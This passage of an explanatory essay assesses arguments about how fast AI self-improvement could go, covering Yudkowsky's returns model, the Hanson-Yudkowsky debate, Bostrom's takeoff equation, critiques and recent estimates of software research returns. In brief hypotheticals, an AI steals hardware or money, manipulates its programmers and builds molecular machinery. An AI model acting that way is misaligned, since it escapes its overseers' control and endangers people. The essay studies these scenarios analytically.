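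Changes that affect mental ability matter most for premise 4, but they are much harder to interpret. Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. The score that predicts results on intelligence tests today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, almost all of it before about 2,000 years ago. The standard deviation here measures how much people's polygenic scores vary, so the figure is a change in a genetic predictor, not in IQ. For most of that period nobody could read or took tests, and it is unclear which trait selection favoured. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of traits linked to diabetes, and the predictor of brain volume showed no trend.

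Even on the very generous assumption that the whole shift corresponded to IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the gain would be 11 points in ten thousand years, or about 0.02 points in the 18 years of Hawking's comparison. The Flynn effect raised scores by 11 points in less than forty years. Selection can also change direction. In Iceland during the past century, it acted against genetic variants that predict more years of schooling.

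### Choosing among embryos

Deliberate genetic change could be much faster than natural selection, but Kurzweil thought it would still be absurdly slow. In a comment on his website, which Angelica quoted, he wrote that machines would pass the human level by the time the first engineered generation had grown up. His timing was too early. When children born in 2001 turned 18 in 2019, no machine was near the human level in all areas, though no engineered generation had grown up either.

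The method nearest to practice selects embryos instead of editing them. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of each embryo and implants the one with the highest predicted value for some trait. The average gain over a random choice is the product of three numbers:

gain = *r* × *σ* × *k*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the genetic differences between siblings, *k* is how many standard deviations the best of a group lies above the average, and *r* is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1. The best-known estimates for intelligence come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table, reports that they set *σ* at 7.5 IQ points and simulated ten million couples. For the best of ten embryos, *k* is about 1.54, so perfect prediction would yield a gain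 of 11.5 points in one generation, which equals the generous figure for ten thousand years of natural selection.

Adding embryos brings diminishing returns. The best of a hundred is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain only from 11.5 points to about 19.

Genetic prediction is also far from perfect. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern calculated that using the best predictor of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points. Most patients have fewer than ten, and some embryos don't survive freezing or implantation. After accounting for such losses in two groups of real patients, he expected gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, a later article, gives more optimistic estimates of about 6 points for ten embryos and 10.5 for a hundred.

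Part of the disagreement is about how much of what a predictor detects comes from the child's own genes. Parents pass on an upbringing as well as DNA, and a predictor that partly measures upbringing is less useful for choosing between siblings, who share it. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical post, gives an example in which genes explain only 14% of the variation once family effects are removed. For a trait measured on the IQ scale, the formula then gives a gain of at most about 6 points from ten embryos.

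Embryo selection on several traits at once is already available, and according to Gwern the first baby selected this way was born in mid-2020. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and nothing since suggests that they were too cautious.

They saw greater potential in iterated embryo selection. Laboratory workers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat the cycle perhaps every six months. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from MIRI, the AI safety institute where Shulman had been a research fellow, suggested that this might be one of only two human enhancements that could change how AI turns out. The other was whole brain emulation. MIRI could not tell whether the change would be for the better, because more intelligent people might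 make AI safer or just build it sooner.

The technique is still a long way off. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a forum, explains that the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Although the cycles would compress many generations of selection into a few years, the resulting children would grow up at the usual speed. According to a comment on *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the same forum, an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher, so Hawking's 18 years was, if anything, too short.

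### Connecting brains to computers

Hawking's preferred remedy avoids this delay, since an adult could use an implant at once. Bostrom doubted that implants would achieve much. According to *SRG 4*, he argued that they carry serious health risks and have to compete with eyes, ears and hands, which already move information into and out of the brain very well, and that the brain's own processing is probably a bottleneck anyway. He also thought that copying knowledge directly from one brain to another would be infeasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

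When Bostrom wrote, the existing implants were medical devices that relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, helped paralysed patients communicate and let them control robot arms. Implants have improved since then. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first device into a person in January 2024, and the patient, who was paralysed, used it to move a cursor on a screen. This greatly helps someone who cannot use a mouse, but it restores an ordinary ability rather than creating a new one.

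Even with a much better connection between brain and computer, the brain would still be the slower of the two. Suppose a person's part of a task takes a tenth of the total time and a computer's part takes the rest. If the computer becomes 4,096 times as fast, the whole task goes only about ten times as fast, because the person's part takes as long as before. A person and a computer together can keep up with machines working alone only while the machines cannot do the person's part, or cannot do it as well.

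## Yudkowsky's 2013 report on how fast self-improvement could go

Hawking's figures show how slowly human bodies and brains change, but they don't show whether machines would improve at a growing rate. Yudkowsky addressed this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI. He wanted to replace Good's "unquestionably" with a quantitative question about how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. He called the answer the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could invest in more copies of itself, faster processors, a larger "brain" or better algorithms, and the returns on each might differ. He guessed that better algorithms would bring the largest returns and extra copies the smallest.

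Many of the report's ideas date from a long exchange of blog posts between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson in 2008, which they later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities.

### The Chicago reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Yudkowsky takes from this example the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron.

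If *k* is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), which is ten if *k* is 0.9 and a thousand if *k* is 0.999. Fermi's team kept the pile below the threshold with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Each time they pulled the last rod out a little, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi had it pulled out another twelve inches, which raised *k* to 1.0006, and the count kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes the team let the pile run, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

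When *k* is 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double, so the speed depends on how long a generation takes. In the Chicago pile, 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction had to wait for them because *k* would have been only 0.9946 without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would face a similar delay if it had to wait for a new chip factory or slow laboratory equipment, but not if it could rewrite its own software or rent more servers.

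Yudkowsky didn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the threshold lay between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody can calculate such a threshold for AI. An AI also has to find a different improvement each time, whereas fissions are all alike, so its *k* could start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

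A *k* below 1 gives what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. The argument for it is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back log₁₀ 1,000, or 3 units. If it adds these to the original work, it gets back log₁₀ 1,003, or 3.0013, and the next round raises this by less than a millionth. Engineers might still build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve little more than one, and employing people might be cheaper.

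If *k* is just above 1, the result is a steady speed-up, which Yudkowsky calls combustion. The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially without exploding. AIs would join it as workers, each contributing a tiny fraction of the total, and growth would quicken as their labour became cheaper. He attributes this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double, compared with about fifteen years now.

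An explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and short cycles. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals access to far more hardware. It learns to predict how proteins fold, emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machinery and faster computers. Protein folding has turned out to be a poor milestone, because DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that could do nothing else, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020. Designing a molecular factory is much harder and may still require general intelligence.

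Past investments in computing and research haven't all followed the same pattern of returns. When programmers run the same chess program on exponentially faster hardware, its rating rises only in a straight line. But better algorithms raised the rating from 2,700 for IBM's Deep Blue to 3,202 for the later Deep Rybka 3, which used about a fifth as much computing power. A player rated that much higher would expect to score about 95% against the other. Intel had to spend exponentially more on research, but its chips' power grew even faster. Yudkowsky concluded that there was no general law of returns, and that people should model what causes progress in each case.

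### Human evolution as evidence about returns

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out is the evolution of the human brain. Hawking used evolution to measure how slowly humans change, which bears on premise 4. Yudkowsky asks whether each improvement natural selection made to the brain was harder to achieve than the one before, which bears on premise 2. The slowness of evolution supports Hawking's argument because it makes humans poor competitors, and Yudkowsky's because it suggests that brains can't be very hard to improve if such a slow, blind process managed it.

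By Yudkowsky's dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking relative of humans with a brain not much larger than an ape's, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had needed ten times as much evolution as the first, it would have taken 32 million years.

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that these are just three named groups of fossils, and the steps between them may not be equal. He answers that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shape suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. This is a judgement by eye, and steady progress over five million years proves little, because that is less than 1% of the time since the first animal brains, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The size of the gain is better evidence, because if returns had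 been logarithmic and selection had pushed equally hard throughout, that last 1% should have added almost nothing.

The argument also depends on humans' inability to use their inventions to get larger brains or faster neurons. People invented farming, writing and computers with brains of essentially the same design, whereas an AI could use its inventions to make comparable improvements to itself. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compared this difference to two ways of using the interest on a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $30 in three years, while one who buys more bonds with it earns compound interest.

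In symbols, let *W* be the total work done on a mind's design, and *I* the resulting intelligence. Natural selection did this work from outside the mind at a roughly constant rate, but a self-improving machine does the work itself. In the simplest case, it works at a rate equal to its intelligence, so d*W*/d*t* = *I*.

| Intelligence *I* in terms of work *W* | If work comes from outside at a constant rate | If the machine does the work |
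|---|---|---|
| log *W* | Progress slows down | Progress still slows down |
| √*W* | Progress slows down | Progress is steady |
| *W* | Progress is steady | Exponential growth |
| *W*² | Progress speeds up | Hyperbolic growth |

Premise 2, read as doublings at equal or shorter intervals, holds only in the last two rows. Self-improvement makes any of these curves steeper, but it can't turn strongly diminishing returns into an explosion. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires that evolution's returns were at least roughly proportional to the work, and that the machine's curve resembles evolution's. He thought such equations could explain why past trends might not continue, but couldn't describe a real self-improving AI.

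### Brain size and selection pressure

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better organisation of the brain, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when greater size is all that is needed. Still, the fourfold increase shows that not every real gain in intelligence requires a hundred times more hardware.

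Yudkowsky draws a further argument from the brain's energy use. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or fighting disease. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy to the rest of the body. Human ancestors' brains grew, so better organisation must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total.

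This is a good argument that returns had not run out, but it doesn't establish how large they were. It also measures returns in surviving offspring, and Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child. Brains also did not keep growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, so there has probably been no strong selection for brain size in recent prehistory.

A more serious difficulty is that years are a poor measure of how much selection took place. Once human ancestors competed mainly by outwitting one another, selection on the brain may have become far stronger. Steady progress per year would then hide diminishing returns per unit of selection. Yudkowsky replies with two standard results from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and takes about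 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations, or more than 150,000 years. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen very far, evolution would almost have stopped.

However, the formulas set a minimum for the reproductive advantage, not for the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if people prefer the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest gains a large reproductive advantage. Being slightly better also brings a large reward in any other contest between close rivals. An AI working on a hard technical problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better.

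Humans might also owe their success to a change that can happen only once. Unlike chimpanzees, they can pass on what they learn through language, so knowledge accumulates. If most of the human advantage comes from crossing this threshold, bigger brains and better algorithms might not bring another comparable gain. Yudkowsky answers that every invention happens only once, and that humans are probably not far past the threshold, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. This expectation about future thresholds is reasonable, but the evolutionary record contains no evidence about them.

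### A lineage that succeeded

People can only study the evolution of intelligence on a planet where it happened. Shulman and Bostrom had discussed the bias this creates, and Yudkowsky's report adds that it affects some parts of the record much more than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. Among the very few who succeed, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken no longer, on average, than one that normally takes ten. The time a successful lockpicker spent on a lock is therefore almost useless for judging how hard the lock was.

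By the same reasoning, the history of a planet with intelligent life may include several wildly improbable steps, but these should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. One is therefore unlikely to fall within the few million years since *Australopithecus*, and probably not even within the fifty million years since humans' ancestors were about as intelligent as mice. The bias could conceal great difficulty in evolving something like a mouse, but it only slightly weakens the argument about the later evolution of human intelligence.

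The human example still has a more ordinary selection problem. The ancestors of chimpanzees had the same starting point and the same amount of time, and nothing comparable happened to them. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that human ancestors had happened upon a cascade, in which each improvement opened the way to the next, and he acknowledged that this was a sample of one. One case can show that a long run of good returns is possible, but not that it is typical. In his 2013 report he replies that most AI designs may stall, but as long as people keep trying new ones, the first that doesn't stall is the one that matters.

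### From blind selection to engineering

Natural selection has no foresight, so it has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. Yudkowsky infers that improving a mind should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution at every stage. Since evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* from nothing than to go from there to *Homo sapiens*, he would also expect the last part to be short for engineers.

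The second inference doesn't follow from the first. Engineers could find the early stages far easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier. Yudkowsky considers a case where engineers need eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. He admits that this is possible but says it would astonish him, because he sees no reason for the two curves to differ in just that way.

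AI has since developed in a different order from animals. Language models learned to write essays and solve mathematical problems without first acquiring a mouse's ability to find its way around a barn, so evolution's timetable is a poor guide to which abilities engineers will find hard. The models also learned largely from text written by people, which had no counterpart in natural selection. Such text may be more useful for reaching the human level than for going far beyond it.

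Evolution was blind, but Yudkowsky cites an estimate that it went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it arrived at humans. An AI developer can run only a few large experiments, so they have to choose each one far better. The evolutionary record is good evidence that a path of steady improvement exists up to the human level. For progress beyond that level, Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for improvement to become much harder at just that point, and that human brains do many tasks badly, such as multiplying three-digit numbers mentally.

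### Hanson's objection

Hanson also expected machines to bring much faster growth, based on three earlier jumps in the growth rate that came with the first humans, farming and industry. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to every month. He has since given the transition more time, roughly a decade according to a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. But he rejected the idea that a single AI could race ahead of everyone else, which he summarised in *Foom Debate, Again* as a "small project machine in a basement" taking over the world within, say, a weekend.

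Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Despite its large head start and its plan for self-improvement, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds also depend on many small insights and, like cities, have too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign all at once.

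He also doubted that there were enough big insights to find. Twenty discoveries that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it a million times as effective. But there are more than eight billion people, so a machine that started at the level of one person would need about thirty-three doublings to match them all, and it might start well below one person's level. Meanwhile, its rivals would copy, buy or independently find the same improvements.

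Yudkowsky replied that people can't borrow a better brain the way they can borrow a tool. Human ancestors pulled ahead of chimpanzees because useful mutations could not pass from one species to the other. Improvements to one AI's code might likewise be useless to an AI with a different design, and the first AI's owners might keep them secret anyway. He also objected to treating AIs as additional workers, since ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. If returns were high enough, he argued, even a seven-day lead could become decisive.

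Hanson answered that ideas had spread readily among humans since then, and asked what would stop them from spreading among AIs. Yudkowsky partly gave way. By 2013 the success of open-source chess programs, whose developers share their improvements, had persuaded him that a worldwide takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", though he still expected a local one. Several companies have since built competing language models on the same basic design, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

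The two men also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusted concepts such as "optimization power", which nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred growth rates that economists could measure. Yudkowsky thought that measured trends would break once their causes changed. As in his 1996 example, he expected computers to improve faster once their designers ran on computers. This is a strong objection to simply extending a trend, but it doesn't show what the new pace would be, and Hanson's three transitions are too few to settle that either.

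Hawking's conclusion would hold even if no single machine outran the rest. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans would still fall behind if thousands of AIs traded improvements that people could not install in their own heads. Hanson answered that the machines would need property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to endanger these by killing or robbing people. On this view humans might live comfortably as owners and investors, but they would depend on the machines respecting their rights, because they could no longer compete as workers.

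## Bostrom's 2014 equation for the speed of takeoff

Yudkowsky treated the speed of self-improvement as an open research question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, took it up in *Superintelligence* (2014), which came out in Britain in July, five months before Hawking spoke to the BBC. Bostrom expressed the speed as the effort put into improving a machine divided by the machine's resistance to improvement. This equation bears mainly on premise 2, since it shows what has to happen for each improvement to take no longer than the one before.

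### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technology of a developed country in 2014. It ends when the machine far exceeds humanity's combined ability in that year. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last and what people could do in the meantime.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
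| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, try out policies, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions, but hardly build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond carrying out plans made in advance |

Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions took far longer. He still considers a slow takeoff improbable, though by the end of the chapter he says only that it cannot be excluded. AI researchers have been more doubtful of a rapid takeoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a survey in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

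### Optimization power, recalcitrance and the crossover

Bostrom's rule is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In symbols, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimization power (*O*) is the design effort that people and machines spend on making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms. He also notes that recalcitrance can be calculated from the effort and the rate of progress. No observation could therefore contradict the equation, because some value of *R* will fit any combination of the two. It yields a prediction only when combined with a claim about how *O* and *R* change.

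Bostrom expects optimization power to rise throughout the takeoff. At first most of it comes from people, and a promising machine attracts more researchers and money. Later the system may reach what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. From then on, any gain in ability brings a proportional gain in optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and Bostrom thinks the doubling time might be as short as seconds in some scenarios.

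### Why Bostrom expected low recalcitrance

Bostrom first looks at ways of raising human intelligence and finds them slow. Better diet has already brought most of its gains outside the poorest countries, and genetic enhancement is slow because the enhanced children must first grow up. Better networks and organisations raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. That figure is a loose guess, but it supports premise 4 more directly than Hawking's comparison with genes, because it includes much of what people achieve through culture.

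Bostrom argues that, for machines, the difficulty of reaching the human level is a poor guide to the difficulty of going beyond it. Programmers might lack a single insight for decades, then find it and build a machine that immediately passes the human level. Or a system might contain a general reasoner whose improvement goes unnoticed because specialised parts still give better answers. When the reasoner overtakes them, the whole system suddenly starts to improve. But the reasoner was improving at the same pace all along, so this second example shows how observers could overestimate recalcitrance, not why recalcitrance would be low.

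Bostrom concedes that nobody can predict how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI. His case therefore relies on two other resources, hardware and what he calls content. To illustrate content, he imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. As for hardware, if the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. A program that already needed a supercomputer would be much more expensive to expand.

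He also says recalcitrance might rise, because developers usually make the easiest improvements first and leave the harder ones for later. However, some improvements make others easier, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the middle is slow but the last pieces go in quickly.

### One system under three assumptions

A small example shows how strongly the speed of takeoff depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system starts with intelligence *I* = 1 and optimization power is *I* + 1, where *I* comes from the system and 1 comes from human engineers. The system starts at the crossover because the two contributions are equal.

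If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows at the rate *I* + 1, and the solution is *I* = 2e*ᵗ* − 1. If recalcitrance rises as *I* + 1, it cancels the growth in effort, so intelligence grows at a constant rate and *I* = 1 + *t*. If recalcitrance falls as 1/(*I* + 1), intelligence grows at the rate (*I* + 1)², and *I* = 1/(0.5 − *t*) − 1.

| Time | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
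|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | no finite value |
| 1 | 2 | 4.4 | |
| 3 | 4 | 39 | |

The three cases start with different recalcitrance (2, 1 and ½), which exaggerates the contrast a little. The pattern is the same if all three start at 1. Intelligence then reaches 7 at time 3 when recalcitrance rises, and becomes infinite at time 1 when recalcitrance falls. Even a mild rise in recalcitrance prevents exponential growth. If recalcitrance grows only as the square root of *I* + 1, intelligence at time 3 is about 7.5 instead of 39.

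Like the earlier formula for generations of machines, the example has no unit of time, so the 39-fold rise under constant recalcitrance could take three years or thirty. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, makes the related point that exponential growth is not necessarily an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially.

Bostrom's own illustration assumes falling recalcitrance. He supposes that a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, about the historical pace of computing. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity. He then assumes that recalcitrance keeps falling this way after the crossover, when the system adds its own effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and the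 formula gives infinite capacity at 18 months.

The effort behind computing was not constant, however, because chip companies had to keep adding researchers to maintain the pace. Even so, recalcitrance measured in transistors fell steeply, since the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Hanson's objection about hardware is more serious, because recalcitrance could fall when measured in transistors while rising when measured in discoveries.

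### From the village idiot to Einstein

Bostrom thought people overestimate recalcitrance partly because they judge intelligence by the differences among humans. He took the idea from Yudkowsky and gave the best-known version of it in a 2015 TED talk. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes the talk at length. Bostrom said most people imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten at the other. On his own line, AI starts at zero and needs many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot. But "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he told the audience, and AI passes Witten a few moments later.

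The picture is right that human brains share one basic design, so the difference between a dull person and a brilliant one may be small in engineering terms. But an engineer who doesn't know what causes it may still need a long time to reproduce it. Small differences in design can also have large effects, which is why Einstein's abilities are so rare.

AI has since moved through the human range over years and at different speeds in different skills. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, whereas today's complete tasks that take hours or days. The same systems still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. A single scale of intelligence cannot represent a machine that is better than Einstein at one task and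 worse than a junior engineer at another.

### Six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom argues for premise 3 in his sixth chapter, where he lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has a superpower if it excels at the corresponding task.

Bostrom expected an early self-improving AI to be good at mathematics and programming but perhaps poor at understanding people. He argued that if it were good enough at intelligence amplification, which includes programming AI, it could build whatever abilities it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. An AI might also start with a different strength. A brilliant strategist, for example, could arrange for human programmers to make it more intelligent.

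This is a stronger form of Chalmers's partial fix, because the machine improves itself instead of building a specialist. It has the same weakness, which is that some skills are hard to test.

Chan and colleagues note that AI has improved quickly in mathematics and programming because models can generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. AI research has similar feedback, but biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds that even unlimited computing power might not produce skill in areas with no clear way to rate the results. Bostrom left open whether a machine could have some superpowers and lack others for a significant time. This looks quite likely on present evidence, but a machine with only the hacking and technology superpowers could already be very dangerous.

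### Unused resources and missing quantities

Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book in autumn 2014, didn't find the argument for a fast takeoff convincing. She asked why a machine that reads quickly and well would not already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. Likewise, if extra hardware was cheap and useful, the developers would have bought it before the machine reached the human level. Most of the content and hardware that Bostrom's argument relies on for a fast takeoff would then already have been used before the takeoff began.

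One reply is that a machine might be unable to use a library at all until it crosses some threshold of understanding, but anyone who argues this would have to explain why the threshold is so sharp. A human-level machine might also earn or steal money for hardware its developers could not afford, which would help a small project much more than a large company. Each reserve can be used only once, so it could cause a jump in ability but not a lasting acceleration.

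Grace was right about content. Developers trained language models on a large part of the internet long before the models approached human level, and Chan and colleagues expect that from 2028 the supply of new text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. She was only partly right about hardware, because companies buy enormous amounts of it but can also use it to run many copies of a finished model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher one working day. That amounts to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

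Grace also objected that Bostrom didn't estimate how much optimization power would grow or where the crossover lay, so readers could not tell how AI would differ from any other technology that attracts investment and helps its own makers. For example, if Google's search engine became 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but far too weak to matter, and most tools contribute just as little to their own improvement.

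Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review of the book, adds that Grace found little sign that more funding for a technology speeds up progress. Her example was renewable energy, where public funding jumped around 1980 but the measures of progress hardly changed. One field is a small sample, and effort can take years to show results. Still, Bostrom needed evidence that progress responds to effort and offered very little.

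### Benthall and the limits of prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacked the assumption about recalcitrance. He let both optimization power and recalcitrance rise linearly with intelligence, as in the rising case above, and found that intelligence then grows linearly. He also wrote that Bostrom doesn't mention that recalcitrance could rise. Bostrom does mention it, immediately after introducing the equation, but Benthall is right that the book's calculations leave it out.

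He then tried to show that recalcitrance would in fact rise, at least for prediction. Any intelligent system has to predict the results of its actions, including the results of changes to itself, so if prediction is very hard to improve, self-improvement should stall. Benthall models prediction with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data. A system could improve its predictions in four ways:

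- **Accuracy.** It could apply the rule more exactly, but it cannot do better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Starting assumptions.** It could begin with better prior probabilities, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- **Data.** It could gather better data, but for this it needs the outside world.

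He concludes that a system cannot improve much by rewriting its own code, and that anyone worried about AI should pay attention to who controls data and hardware.

The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall doesn't show that they are close to the human level. Applying Bayes' rule exactly is impossibly slow for most real problems, so every practical system relies on approximations, and there may be enormous room to improve them. He is also too strict about starting assumptions. A system can test many learning methods on past data and keep the one that learns best, which gives it better assumptions for the next problem. Human AI researchers improve their systems in much the same way.

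Benthall concedes that the difficulty of acquiring data is unknown and that his argument is not decisive. This is a large concession because AI companies supply their systems with new data and hardware all the time. In mathematics and programming, models can also produce useful data by checking their own attempts. His argument is therefore good against a program that improves itself without new data or hardware from outside, but much weaker against a company that uses AI to do its research.

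The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio raised a similar possibility without relying on Bayes' rule. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. This could explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. He described such views as informed guesses. He also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility.

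### Returns to software research

Since 2024, researchers have tried to supply the quantities that Grace found missing, and most have narrowed the question. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops with different time lags. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because developers can use a better program almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually needs years of manufacturing and construction.

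Their model assumes that AI does all the research. It measures software quality, *A*, by how efficiently a program uses computing power, and combines it with the amount of research labour, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*¹⁻ᵝ × *E*ᵠ, where the exponent φ stands for what Chan and colleagues write as λ

In Bostrom's terms, the labour factor is optimization power, and *A*ᵝ⁻¹ is recalcitrance. The ratio *r* = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. Over the long run, software quality doubles *r* times for each doubling of research labour. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the doubled workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

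Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the economist Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They use the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01) and assume that software efficiency starts at its present rate of doubling every 4.5 months. They calculate that each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

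The estimates are very uncertain, though. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1. With β kept at 1.01, the same formula can be used to calculate how the time needed for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, varies across this range.

| Value of *r* | Time for a thousandfold gain in software efficiency |
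|---|---|
| 0.38 | 52 years |
| 1 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 2.2 years |
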